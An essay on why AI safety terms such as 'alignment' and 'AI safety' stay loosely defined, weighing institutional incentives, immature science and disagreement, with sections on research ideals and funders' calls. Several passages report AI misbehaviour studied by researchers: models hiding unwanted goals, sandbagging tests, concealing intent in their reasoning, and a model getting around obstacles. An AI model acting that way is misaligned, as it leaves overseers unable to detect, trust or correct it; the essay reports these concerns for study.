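# Institutional incentives and the loose definition of core AI safety terms

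## How a loose term can serve an institution, and how to tell whether it does

AI safety is the field of research and policy that tries to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence, whether through misuse, accidents or systems that pursue aims their makers did not want. Researchers call a system "aligned" when it does roughly what people want. A "dangerous capability" is an ability that could make a model a threat, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. "Responsible scaling" is a promise to match stronger models with stronger safeguards. The field's core terms, including these three, appear in company policies, grant programmes, contracts and statutes, but few have a definition that all their users would accept.

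Critics of the industry suspect that loose terms are convenient for companies, since it is hard to hold a company to a vague promise. People who work in the field often reply that they would define the terms if they knew how, or that the users of a term want different things from it. Both sides are making claims about why the terms are loose, which a text alone rarely shows. It helps to start by identifying the kind of looseness involved.

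### Three kinds of looseness

A term is vague when its definition leaves borderline cases unsettled. "Superintelligence" usually means an AI well above human ability, with no agreed standard for how far above or at how many things. The word covers both a system somewhat better than the best experts and an imagined computer the size of a planet, so two people arguing over what "a superintelligence" could do may have very different machines in mind.

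Polysemy is a different problem, in which one word has several related meanings. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, give "agent" as an example. In everyday speech an agent deliberates, forms intentions and can deserve blame, while in computer science it can be any program that turns inputs into actions. Each meaning may be clear enough by itself, but because the two are related, a reader can switch from one to the other without noticing. This is unlikely with unrelated meanings, such as "ball" for a toy and "ball" for a dance.

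The last kind is a written threshold with no test for it. Several frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, have published safety frameworks, which are policies on how they will assess and limit severe risks from those models. A framework typically contains capability thresholds, levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards. One common threshold is the point at which a model would give a novice substantial help towards building a biological weapon. Replacing "substantial" with "enough to double the chance of success" would remove most of the vagueness, but developers still couldn't test for it directly, because nobody can let novices try to build the weapon and count the successes. Developers therefore rely on a measurable proxy, such as a score on questions about laboratory work, but nobody knows what score corresponds to the threshold.

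These problems have different solutions. An author can resolve polysemy in one sentence by saying which meaning is intended. Resolving vagueness requires deciding where to draw a line. Developing a missing test may take years of research. "The science is young" is therefore a good excuse for a threshold without a test, but a poor one for a word that shifts between two known meanings.

### What looseness can buy

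In 1984 the communication scholar Eric Eisenberg argued that clarity, which most advice on organisational communication recommends, is a poor standard for judging it. People in organisations pursue several goals that often conflict, and a message open to more than one reading can serve those goals better than a plain one. He called this strategic ambiguity. *Ambiguity in Organization Theory* (Cappellaro, Compagni and Vaara, 2023), a survey of the research, notes that Eisenberg mostly meant deliberate ambiguity but left room for accidental ambiguity that somebody later uses. The wider sense is the useful one for AI safety, so strategic ambiguity here means looseness of meaning that people use or keep because it benefits someone, whether or not anyone planned it.

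Eisenberg also held that ambiguity depends on the sender and the receiver as well as the wording. A detailed text can leave as many readings open as a slogan, so even safety frameworks that run to dozens of pages can be ambiguous.

Loose terms make it easier for people to agree. Eisenberg used the phrase "unified diversity" to describe how people who would quarrel over the details can sign a statement abstract enough for each to read in their own way. Leitch and Davenport (2007), in *Strategic ambiguity as a discourse practice*, followed the word "sustainability" through five documents meant to guide biotechnology in New Zealand, a subject that divided people along ideological lines, and concluded that the word's openness helped the discussion progress. Cappellaro and colleagues describe a merger in which the parties began with a fairly detailed principle for dividing services between sites,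 then removed details so that everyone could sign comfortably.

A loose term can serve an institution without anyone being fooled. Star and Griesemer (1989), in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, studied the early decades of the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at Berkeley, where professional biologists depended on amateur collectors, trappers, a wealthy patron and university administrators. Although these groups had no common theory of what the museum was for, they shared what Star and Griesemer call boundary objects, which are loose enough for each group to adapt to its own needs and stable enough for all of them to recognise. The state of California was one such object. The amateurs' maps of it showed campsites, trails and places to collect, while the biologists' maps had the same outline but were filled with shaded ecological zones. For the administrators, work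 on California fitted the university's duty to the people of the state. These objects emerged as the groups worked together, and no single party designed them as a means of cooperation. Star and Griesemer conclude that people can do science together without consensus, and that some shared concepts work partly because they are "fairly vague".

Loose language also keeps an institution's options open. Leitch and Davenport's *Strategic ambiguity in communicating public sector change* (2002) examines New Zealand's main science-funding agency during a period of upheaval. Loose language gave the agency time to work out its internal procedures while it signalled its direction to outsiders. The benefit depends a good deal on which document is loose. *The Burden of Ambiguity* (2018) describes a cooperative whose ambiguous bylaws allowed members to reinterpret their goals and make the changes they needed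 to become solvent, but whose ambiguous job descriptions left key positions dysfunctional and led to a crisis.

When critics of AI companies object to loose terms, they usually have denial in mind. Eisenberg observed that a sender who speaks ambiguously leaves the receiver to interpret the message, and can later disown any awkward reading. A developer that promises "appropriate safeguards" can answer nearly any complaint by saying that it had safeguards and thought them appropriate. Cappellaro and colleagues cite research on an especially harmful case, in which tobacco executives combined ambiguity with incomplete and biased information so that outsiders could not properly judge the industry.

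Finally, a loose text can leave a hard choice to somebody else. Lawyers call this the choice between rules and standards. A speed limit of 100 kilometres an hour is a rule, and an order to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes the two by when their content is settled. Lawmakers settle the content of a rule before people act, while a court settles the content of a standard afterwards. Rules typically take more work to write, because somebody has to determine the right speed in advance. Standards tend to take more work to use, because each driver has to guess what the law requires and each court has to decide. If a rule takes R more work to write than a standard and saves s each time someone applies it, it saves work overall after n uses if n × s is greater than R. People are also more likely to do what the lawmakers wanted when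 they can easily find out what a rule requires of them. However, a rule may forbid some harmless conduct and miss some that does harm.

By Kaplow's reasoning, a drafter with no interest in loopholes might well choose a standard rather than a rule for frontier AI. There are few developers and few models, and the technology changes quickly, so a rule that took a lot of work to write would be used only a few times before it went out of date. But in Kaplow's scheme, a court eventually applies the standard. With a voluntary safety framework, the company that writes the standard normally also decides whether it has met it. This leaves the hard choice to the company's future managers, who will make it when they have a finished model and competitors to worry about.

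### The argument about "glosslighting"

LaCroix and colleagues, two philosophers at Durham University and a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, have made the fullest case that the vocabulary of AI works this way. They note that polysemy, where one word has several related senses, is usually innocent because speakers don't need one exact sense for every word. In their account, polysemy becomes strategic when a speaker conveys different senses to different audiences, or conveys two senses to the same audience but can still deny one of them. Strategic polysemy need not be malicious, since puns also rely on it.

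They call the variety they object to "glosslighting", a blend of "glossary" and "gaslight". Somebody gives a familiar word a narrow technical definition. The familiar meaning still impresses people, but when a critic objects, the speaker retreats to the technical one. "Hallucination", for instance, ordinarily means perceiving something that is not there. Applied to a language model, it means false or invented output, but it also suggests a mind that has misperceived something, though the model doesn't perceive anything. A researcher embarrassed by that suggestion can say that the word only ever referred to a kind of statistical error.

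Their best textual evidence concerns "chain of thought", the practice of having a model write out intermediate steps before its answer. In a well-known paper on the method, Jason Wei and colleagues left open whether the network was "actually 'reasoning'". Yet the paper's title says that the method elicits reasoning, so the same document contains both the strong claim and a caveat to fall back on if that claim is challenged.

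LaCroix and colleagues make the same charge about "alignment". To the public and policymakers, the word suggests moral harmony between machines and people. In practice, developers usually work with narrow proxies, such as a model trained to predict which answers people prefer. A company can therefore hint that its systems are ethical while committing itself only to a technique. LaCroix and colleagues also remark that an older generation of programmers would have called much misalignment a bug.

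This can happen without anyone setting out to deceive, when a word has more than one reading, its audiences have different background knowledge, and institutions reward the exciting reading. Such words make researchers' work seem new, help companies stand out, give journalists a story, and give investors a picture of growth. As each group repeats them, the attention brings in money, and the money rewards more of the same language. LaCroix and colleagues compare this with the unintentional dogwhistle, an idea from the philosopher Jennifer Saul. A person may repeat a coded phrase such as "inner city" without knowing the code and still spread the attitude it carries.

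In their view, foreseeability takes the place of intent. Anyone who borrows a loaded everyday word when they could have coined a new one has made a choice. If non-experts are almost certain to misread the word, continuing to use it is a kind of wilful disregard, and scare quotes and footnotes do not fix that. They concede that sciences normally begin with inexact everyday words and sharpen them later, but they object that this can be done carelessly. They point to the social damage that followed when the public took up Darwinian talk of "fitness" and "superiority".

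LaCroix and colleagues give a persuasive account of how a loose vocabulary could sustain itself, but weaker evidence that it does. They argue from examples and don't measure effects, such as what readers take "alignment" to mean, how often speakers retreat to a technical definition, or whether projects with loaded names get more funding than those with plain ones. They cite one finding from consumer research, that people who know less about AI are more receptive to it, but that finding is about knowledge, not wording. Their charge also depends on how far a term's technical meaning is from its everyday one, so it weakens for a word like "reasoning" as systems come to do more of what the everyday word describes.

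LaCroix and colleagues count polysemy as strategic if its effects are foreseeable and institutions reward it. A word could qualify even if it is loose only because nobody understands the subject, provided it happens to help a company raise money. They may be right about what such words do without having explained why the words stay loose.

### Why a benefit is not yet a cause

There are three rival explanations for why a term stays loose. The incentive explanation is that looseness serves the institutions that use the term. The immaturity explanation is that nobody yet knows how to define or measure the thing it refers to. The disagreement explanation is that the term's users want different things, so no definition would satisfy them all.

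The immaturity explanation has a reasonable defence. Someone who uses "aligned" to mean roughly "wants what we want", and who cannot say what it means for a machine to want something, is reporting the state of knowledge accurately. A formal definition at that stage might capture the wrong thing and hide where the confusion lies. The museum at Berkeley, where each group understood California in its own way, is a benign example of disagreement. All three explanations can also hold at once. A loose word is useful to someone building a coalition because the members disagree, and a company that would rather not commit itself can use real scientific uncertainty as an excuse.

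An institution can benefit from a loose term without that benefit being the reason the term stays loose, just as umbrella sellers benefit from rain without causing it. To show that the term stays loose because the institution benefits, one has to show how the benefit affects the wording. People may notice the advantage and knowingly strike out more precise drafts. Competition between terms can also favour a loose one without anyone noticing. Cappellaro and colleagues report a study of "total quality management", a management fashion whose name took on many meanings with little collective intention. The more meanings it had, the more easily managers everywhere could adopt it. If neither process is at work, the benefit is a side effect, and the term would have been just as loose without it.

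Looseness does not always help an institution, either. Several studies in the same survey found that ambiguity helps an organisation launch a change but hinders carrying it out. One study, of the responsible investment movement, found that a very ambiguous framing gave a false impression of progress and hid the differences between participants. If a term stays loose after its looseness has begun to hurt the institution that uses it, incentives are a less likely explanation.

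### Four tests

The explanations part company over what should happen when circumstances change.

| What to look for | If incentives keep the term loose | If the science is immature | If the users disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone with power demands precision | A workable definition soon arrives | No definition arrives, or only a poor proxy | One side's definition wins and the others reject it |
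| Someone proposes a precise version | Those who would bear its cost resist or remove it | Experts object whether or not they stand to lose | Objections follow people's aims |
| A threshold comes near | The wording loosens | The wording follows new evidence, towards stricter or looser | The wording moves when the balance between users shifts |
| The same institution writes about equally hard matters | It is precise where precision pays | It is loose there too | It is precise wherever its users agree |

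A demand for a precise definition from a regulator, a court or a large customer is the closest thing to an experiment, because it suddenly changes an institution's incentives without changing the science. If a usable definition appears within months, ignorance was probably not the cause of the delay. But people who do not know how to measure something will, under enough pressure, measure something similar instead, so one also has to check whether the new definition captures what the term was supposed to mean.

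Resistance to a precise definition is easy to find but harder to interpret. The people whom the definition would disadvantage often know the most about its flaws, and an objection can be both self-interested and correct. It helps to look at what they propose instead, because a company that rejects one metric and offers a better one is behaving differently from a company that finds fault with each metric in turn. The removal of details is also ambiguous evidence. In the merger, removing the details served everyone who wanted to sign, which fits the disagreement explanation at least as well as the incentive one.

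The Sicilian Mafia is an extreme case of wording that shifts under pressure. Cappellaro and colleagues, describing their own earlier study, report that it moved to a new type of ambiguity whenever the authorities made progress in seeing through the old one. Companies can have an innocent reason to revise a threshold as they approach it, because that is when they first find out whether they drew it well. This matters for Anthropic, which rewrote its scaling policy several times as its models grew stronger. Dates help distinguish learning from evasion, especially whether a company changed the text before or after it saw its test results. The direction of the other changes in the same revision also helps, since a company that is only learning should sometimes find that a threshold was too lax.

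The remaining test looks for a contrast between exact and inexact passages, and the Berkeley museum shows how it can mislead. The museum's director, Joseph Grinnell, was loose about purposes and extremely strict about methods. Collectors had to record the habitat and time of each capture in a standard notebook, and to preserve and label specimens in set ways. Amateurs could follow these instructions without knowing any evolutionary theory, and professionals could then use what they sent in. Grinnell's research needed precision and cooperation needed some looseness, so the contrast was not sinister. Such a contrast proves little unless the two subjects are about equally hard to be exact about. Chips in a data centre are easy to count, so a company that counts them but struggles to define deception has done nothing suspicious. A company has more to explain if it gives a customer numerical guarantees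 about the quality of a model's answers, which are also hard to measure, and then writes only "meaningful assistance" in its weapons threshold. Even then, someone has to judge whether the two matters are equally hard, and the people best placed to do so often work for the company.

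## "Alignment": one word for several research aims

"Alignment" is ambiguous mostly because researchers use it for several different aims. They can describe each aim fairly well, which makes the word a promising case for the incentive explanation. But the confusion began among a handful of researchers who had no product to sell, which complicates that explanation.

### From "Friendly AI" to "alignment"

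In the 2000s Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), described his aim as "Friendly AI", meaning a machine much more capable than people that would still be good for them. According to Rob Bensinger of MIRI, the institute had always used the term for the whole technical problem of making powerful systems safe and pointing them at a chosen goal, but the name suggested that the only difficulty was giving a machine kind values. He says MIRI wanted a generic, "low-content" replacement and worked with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, to introduce "AI alignment".

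The people who took up the word meant different things by it. A 2014 MIRI paper called a smarter-than-human system aligned if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals". Russell used "value alignment" to mean matching a machine's utility function, its numerical ranking of outcomes, to humanity's values. Paul Christiano, who worked at OpenAI when it was still a nonprofit without a commercial product, wrote about "AI control" before switching to "alignment" in 2017 at Bensinger's suggestion. He understood it as a name for the gap between what developers want and what their AI tries to do. Yudkowsky used it for all the research needed to make advanced AI produce "good outcomes in the real world".

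Christiano thought Yudkowsky's definition was terrible. Nearly everyone in AI believes their own work will help produce good outcomes, so nearly everyone could claim to work on alignment, including people who only make systems more capable. Bensinger has since given up on getting everyone to use the same definition, and blames the "messy patchwork" partly on MIRI's failure to coordinate with Russell.

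In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, Christiano (2018) proposed a narrower definition, now usually called intent alignment. An AI is aligned with its operator, H, if it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". Suppose the AI buys apples because it believes H likes them, but H prefers oranges. The AI has made a mistake but is still aligned, because it was trying to do what H wanted. Teaching it more about H's tastes would make it a better assistant without making it more aligned. The definition also sets aside what people ought to want, so an AI could be aligned with a criminal.

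Christiano called this definition "extremely imprecise". One difficulty is that nobody knows quite what it means for a neural network to try to do something. Knowing the objective that shaped a system is not enough to tell us what it is trying to do. Evolution optimised people for reproduction, but people do not generally aim to have as many children as possible. He thought "what H wants" was even harder to define. He expected a more precise concept to emerge, though perhaps only after much more progress. Christiano was trying to make the word clearer, and his account of its imprecision is the immaturity explanation.

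Even Christiano did not always use the narrow sense. His *AI alignment topics*, an undated note on research that a fund might support, defined alignment as building systems that "robustly advance human interests". When Carroll (2018) surveyed the literature that December in *Overview of current AI Alignment Approaches*, there seemed to be no single accepted definition.

### "Aligned" chatbots

Companies gave "alignment" a more commercial sense when they began to turn language models into assistants. A newly trained language model continues whatever text it receives, so it may answer a question or produce a list of similar ones. In 2022 OpenAI published a paper on InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. OpenAI used a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compared the model's answers, a second model learned to predict which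 answers they preferred, and OpenAI adjusted the first model to score well by those predictions. The paper noted that language models could be untruthful, toxic or unhelpful, and described such models as "not aligned with their users".

This use of the word fits Christiano's definition fairly well, though some safety researchers regard it as a misuse, since any software company would want its chatbot to follow instructions. *What just happened?* (Ngo, 2026), a critical history by a former OpenAI and DeepMind researcher, cites OpenAI's finding that people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, with 175 billion. Parameters are the numbers adjusted during training, and a model with more of them is usually more able. The larger model's problem was probably less a lack of ability than a lack of training to use that ability for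 the person asking. Christiano similarly counts teaching a model to understand instructions as improving its capability, and getting a model that already understands them to follow them as alignment.

The product sense of "alignment" is now in routine use. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI looks for "misaligned behaviors" in users' responses to its models. A user's complaint can reveal a wrong answer or an ignored request, but it is much less likely to reveal that a model is concealing its aims.

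### Three ideals

In *Position: 'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) point out that alignment is a relation, so anyone who uses the word has to answer two questions: what should be aligned, and what should it be aligned to? People tend to argue about the second question, usually by asking whose values an AI should have, but Jha and colleagues note that they often disagree about the first as well. They describe three ideals, each of which answers the two questions differently.

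| Ideal | What should be aligned | To what | An AI is misaligned if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reliability | Behaviour that developers can measure on particular tasks | The developer's intentions | Its output falls short of the most competent output |
| Social judiciousness | AI as people actually use it | A moral or social standard from outside the company | It creates, continues or worsens a harmful social trend |
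| Takeover avoidance | The goals of future systems as capable as people, or more so | Goals that do not lead to a takeover | It works towards bad effects in the world |

Task reliability includes the InstructGPT sense and simpler aims, such as getting a model to describe a photograph accurately. Social judiciousness also takes into account the people and institutions around a model. If a company designs a recommendation system to maximise clicks and it does so by making users addicted, the system is reliable at its task but not socially judicious. Takeover avoidance, the oldest of the three uses, concerns the goals a system actually has. A capable AI with unwanted goals would have reason to hide them until people could no longer stop it, so good behaviour in tests is weak evidence that a system's goals are good.

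Jha and colleagues do not present the list as complete. Other surveys divide the field differently. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024), for example, reports a data-driven study by Kirchner and colleagues that found five clusters of alignment papers, one of them on governance. Intent alignment does not fit neatly under any of the three ideals. It concerns a system's aims, as takeover avoidance does, but measures them against an operator's wishes, much as task reliability does. For example, the AI that bought apples is aligned by Christiano's definition but misaligned by the definition of task reliability.

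### How one improvement can help and harm

Jha and colleagues' main claim is that the ideals compete, so the same work can advance one and set back another. Their leading example is hallucination.

Suppose a chatbot invents court cases when a lawyer asks for precedents, and its developer finds a training method that halves the number of inventions. This is progress in task reliability, because the lawyer wanted real cases, and in social judiciousness, because fewer false claims go into circulation. But if the method gives the model a better grasp of the facts and of its own situation, a model with unwanted goals could use that grasp to scheme against its overseers or to "sandbag", which means deliberately doing badly on tests. Jha and colleagues argue that a researcher focused on takeover may therefore object to the improvement unless it comes with specific countermeasures.

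The disagreement comes from different ideas about what makes AI systems dangerous. Some harms happen because a system is incompetent, as when a predictive policing tool learns a shallow and biased pattern from old arrest records. Others would happen because a system is very competent at the wrong thing. Making models more competent reduces the first kind of harm but may increase the second.

The hallucination example is plausible, but nobody has measured the conflict. Some methods probably reduce hallucination by teaching a model to admit when it doesn't know something, which would be of little use to a schemer. Jha and colleagues themselves say it is an open research question how far work on hallucination increases the abilities a deceptive model would need.

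The evidence is stronger for a conflict over chain of thought. A developer may train a model to keep anything offensive or alarming out of its written reasoning. Users then see more acceptable reasoning, which is an improvement in task reliability. But OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that penalising a model for suspicious thoughts can teach it to hide its intent, which deprives overseers of one of their best warning signs.

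Testing adds to the problem. "It does only what we want" and "it does nothing we don't want" are logically equivalent, but in practice a developer can test whether a model solves a set of mathematics problems and cannot test every way in which it might go wrong. Jha and colleagues mention that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini hallucinated more than its earlier GPT-4.5 on a test of facts about people, as an example of how a model can get better at what developers want while doing more of what they don't want.

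### Objections to the three-way split

Jha and colleagues argue that people who disagree about alignment disagree about facts, not merely values. Almost nobody wants an AI takeover, they reason, so researchers who give preventing one a low priority must think it unlikely. They also reject the objection that a single broad idea of alignment covers all three ideals, because no single ideal can include aims that conflict with each other.

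The second part of this reply is too strong, because a conflict between two parts of a goal doesn't show that there is no broader goal. A drug can help the heart and damage the kidneys, and "health" still covers both. The conflict means somebody has to make a trade-off. A broad word can hide that trade-off, which is reason enough to want more specific words.

A more modest objection is that the ideals rarely conflict in practice. Jha and colleagues find this more plausible and cite work that serves several ideals at once, such as filtering harmful material out of training data. But they note that even outside evaluation, which people in every camp tend to support, requires someone to decide what to evaluate. The EU's AI Act refers to "alignment with human intent", and an official who has to arrange an audit on that basis might get a test for demographic bias when the concern was a model that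 could copy itself, or the reverse. They say that anyone who believes the ideals are broadly compatible should argue for that view. That is fair, though their few examples do not show that conflict is common.

The remaining objection is that the paper has no data on research trends, citations or opinions. Jha and colleagues answer that nobody can count conflicts between aims without first telling the aims apart. They point to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025), which found that researchers in AI ethics and AI safety mostly cite their own side. Citations can reveal separate communities, but not whether those communities have incompatible aims. This is a good defence of doing the conceptual work first, though it leaves open how much harm the confusion does.

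### Who gains from the shared name

If making a better chatbot and preventing a catastrophe are both "alignment", a company can count some of its product development as safety research. Jessica Dai makes this charge in *The Artificiality of Alignment*, a 2023 essay in The Gradient, arguing that financial incentives often turn alignment work into "product development in disguise". RLHF collects people's reactions to a product and uses them to improve it, which companies have long done with focus groups. Anthropic's standard for its models, that they should be helpful, honest and harmless, was also among its main selling points. Dai finds it "a bit too coincidental" that the main lines of alignment research are so well suited to building better products, but does not accuse the researchers of insincerity or want them to stop.

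The coincidence has an innocent explanation. An assistant that tries to do what its user wants is safer in Christiano's sense and is also what customers will pay for, and this would be true even if no company had ever sold a chatbot.

Ngo has more direct evidence that the label mattered. A senior researcher at OpenAI presented WebGPT, a model that could search the internet, as an alignment project, arguing that being able to look things up would make a model more honest. Several researchers who had come to work on alignment joined the project, and Ngo says ChatGPT inherited much of its code. DeepMind presented Sparrow, an early chatbot that later contributed to its Gemini models, as a way of "improving alignment". Anthropic's first paper described a general language assistant as a "laboratory for alignment". According to Ngo, alignment researchers at all three companies first built larger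 language models and then used RLHF to make them usable.

Ngo took part in some of these events and now regrets it, and much of the account rests on memory. The account also cannot show what would have happened if the work had been called something else. Christiano maintains that RLHF mattered less to ChatGPT than people suppose, and that its purpose was to prepare for overseeing stronger systems. Ngo admits not knowing who sincerely believed such arguments and who was rationalising. But if researchers joined product teams because somebody called the work alignment, the companies benefited from the word's broad meaning, whether or not anyone intended it.

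They may also gain customers. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) report in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* that the European Parliament, without any independent evaluation, chose Anthropic's models to provide access to its archives because the company claimed that its training method made them value-aligned. LaCroix and colleagues' charge of glosslighting fits cases like this best.

Companies don't always exploit the ambiguity. In its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, Anthropic said the model appeared to be its "best-aligned" release so far and immediately added that it sometimes took concerning actions to get around obstacles. According to *Section 4a*, a summary of the model's system card, Anthropic also judged that the model probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released. Both judgments can be true, since a more capable model can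 misbehave less often but do more damage when it does. A company trying to exploit the ambiguity would have had little reason to publish the judgment about risk.

### A confusion older than the products

By 2018, MIRI, Russell and Christiano had already given "alignment" different meanings, and Carroll's survey had found no accepted definition. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, so chatbot sales cannot explain why the word was loose to begin with. MIRI chose a vague word on purpose, and a nonprofit that needs allies and donations has its own incentives. But the reason Bensinger gave was that the old name made the problem sound too narrow.

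The early arguments look more like disagreement. Christiano wanted a definition that picked out the problem he thought most urgent. One critic complained that using it felt like accepting Christiano's view of which problems should come first. Bensinger defended a broader sense because he wanted researchers to keep the final outcome in mind. People's objections reflected their aims, as the disagreement explanation predicts. A neutral definition was hard to propose because each one implied a research agenda.

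Later attempts to split "alignment" into narrower terms have not settled its meaning. *"AI Alignment" is a Dangerously Overloaded Term*, a forum post, proposed "aimability" for getting an AI to do what its makers intend and "goalcraft" for choosing good goals. In informal Twitter polls, its author found people about evenly divided over which of the two "alignment" meant. The post also suggests a non-commercial incentive: researchers are drawn to aimability because they can improve a metric and publish a paper. More recently, Zvi Mowshowitz divided the subject into "mundane" and "frontier" alignment in *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on an Anthropic model.

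Choosing one sense would still leave some vagueness. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, notes that OpenAI and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, now have working definitions of misalignment that cover unauthorised, deceptive or otherwise unintended behaviour, whether or not it does harm. This suggests that institutions can be fairly precise when they have an incident to investigate. But unless somebody records the intention beforehand, people can call almost any bad result unintended afterwards. Großmann adds that people's values conflict, are hard to infer from what they do, and may change under the influence of AI, and better definitions will not solve those problems.

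### What a broad word is good for

Some critics think the word is nearly empty. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *The Empty Signifier Problem*, compare it to what the political theorist Ernesto Laclau called an empty signifier, a word such as "order" that can unite people with different demands because it has little fixed content. They want researchers to state which aspects of a model's behaviour matter to them, how they define those aspects, and who decides. Smart and colleagues read 94 papers on value alignment and found that most did not define values. They drew their sample from work citing four influential papers, all with authors at OpenAI or Anthropic, so it may reflect those companies' habits more than the whole field's.

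But for Laclau, a word's emptiness also allows a coalition to form around it. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) makes a practical case for "incompletely theorized agreements", in which people support the same policy for different reasons. Researchers worried about present harms and those worried about future catastrophes could both support audits or rules on what to publish, and work together on aligning AI with the values of many groups, without first settling which danger is worse. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) finds that the two camps already share several policy proposals and a distrust of technology companies. A review of 172 papers, *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), considers missing definitions a problem but calls the inconsistent terminology "understandable" in such a varied field.

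It is less clear that the word has brought these people together. The citation patterns Roytburg and Miller report suggest that the camps can share a vocabulary without reading each other much. *Towards Integrated Alignment* (2025) argues that closer collaboration needs shared terminology, which presumably means terms that collaborators understand in the same way. The Berkeley museum combined loose ideas about the purpose of the work with strict rules for labelling each specimen, whereas alignment research has a similarly loose idea but often lacks comparably strict labels.

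Under Jha and colleagues' advice, the field could keep its broad name, and each paper would state what it was trying to align and to what. A company could tell its customers the same in a sentence or two. If a government asked a supplier which kind of alignment the government was buying and the supplier would not say, that would be much better evidence than we have now that incentives keep the term loosely defined.

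## "AI safety": what funders and governments pay for under the name

Funders have to set some limits on what counts as "AI safety" because they have to decide which applications to reject. They mostly do this in calls for proposals, which list the research they want and occasionally something they don't. Their staff decide the doubtful cases.

### Three calls for research

In early 2025 the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) offered about $40 million over five months for technical research. Its *A Call for AI Safety Research* lists 21 areas, including tests of whether a model can hide dangerous behaviour and methods for reading its internal workings. The foundation's main worry was that AI systems might "pursue goals that no one gave them", and unfair bias and privacy are not among the 21 areas. It starred its favourite topics and marked three others with a dagger to signal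 a high bar for proposals and hint that applicants with a choice should pick something else. It was willing to fund some work outside the list, and admitted that the list leaned towards areas its grant evaluators already knew.

One of the topics marked with a dagger was "conceptual clarity about risks from powerful AI", which is about as close as the foundation came to offering to fund more precise definitions. The foundation called reasoning well about such risks "extremely challenging", and reviewers probably find a conceptual proposal harder to judge than an experiment.

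That July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund whose backers included Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* limits the scope to two questions: how to stop AI systems from carrying out actions that endanger collective security, even if they attempt them, and how to design systems that don't attempt them. Anyone who saw a connection with their own research was welcome to apply. The institute promised in *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* to decide doubtful cases itself, and listed five criteria: relevance, feasibility, innovation, usable results and a capable team. But each funder could also score the final proposals by its own criteria, so the programme had no single standard for a good alignment proposal.

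The US National Science Foundation (NSF), by contrast, runs a programme called AI Forge with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. It covers 15 challenges in interpretability (understanding how a model works), control (keeping its behaviour within limits) and resistance to deliberate attack. NSF's June 2026 announcement of these challenges is about national security and does not contain the word "safety". The topics came from the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, and DARPA (2026) justified them as a way to ensure that secure and reliable systems drive "American AI dominance". At that stage AI Forge had a research agenda and had asked universities to describe their skills, but it had no grants to apply for.

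| Funder | Wants | Leaves out or discourages | Leaves to judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, 2025 | 21 areas, mostly about models with unwanted goals | Three topics with a high bar | Whether to fund work outside the list |
| UK AISI, 2025 | Work on either of two questions about dangerous actions by AI | Small improvements to existing work | Doubtful cases of scope, and each backer's own scoring |
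| NSF and DARPA, 2026 | 15 challenges chosen for national security | Work that duplicates commercial research | Choice of projects, by a forum of universities, companies and officials |

Funders' names for this research differ more than the research itself. All three of AI Forge's research areas also appear in some form among Open Philanthropy's 21. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a post on a forum popular with safety researchers, presented the programme as a way to get "alignment research" into government and military use. According to Oregon State University's *2026 Science of Trustworthy AI Grant*, the foundation Schmidt Sciences pays for research on why models learn the wrong goals, and calls it "trustworthy AI". Someone who studies how to catch a misbehaving model could plausibly propose the same experiment to all four funders by rewriting the opening paragraph for each.

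Funders can state exclusions plainly when they expect many unsuitable applications. According to Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026), Coefficient Giving warned applicants that its 2026 call on AI and global health was not an "AI for good" call for new health tools. By contrast, Research Connect's *Coefficient Giving Navigating Transformative AI Fund* reports that the funder described technical safety research that year as work to make advanced AI "more trustworthy, robust, controllable and aligned". A new health app is much easier to recognise than an untrustworthy model, so the contrast is weak evidence of a motive for defining safety loosely.

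### What a broad call buys

A broad funding call attracts people who would never have thought of themselves as safety researchers. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, including one by economists at Yale and MIT who study how rules and incentives shape behaviour. Open Philanthropy encouraged people who had "barely thought about" its topics to apply, and described its call as partly an experiment to gauge demand. If nobody knows which approach will work, a broad call is a sensible way to look for one.

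Funders also keep room to change their minds. Open Philanthropy warned that its priorities would probably shift, and AI Forge's managers plan to revisit their challenges every six months. By late 2026 GovSignals, which hosts the programme's website, listed a fourth area, "AI assurance". Two other changes had little to do with wording, since a funder with a precise definition could also have made them. UK AISI had promised a second round for summer 2026, but *The Alignment Project* later described a similar programme that year as unlikely. Coefficient Giving closed its call for work on AI governance in January 2026, and its *Request for Proposals* explains that staff moved towards finding gaps in the field themselves.

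Applicants have an obvious reason to describe their existing work as safety research. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) lists "optimizing grant applications" among the ways ordinary AI research comes to pass for safety research, but gives no data on applications. The British figures don't help much either, because they count applicants without showing what they worked on before.

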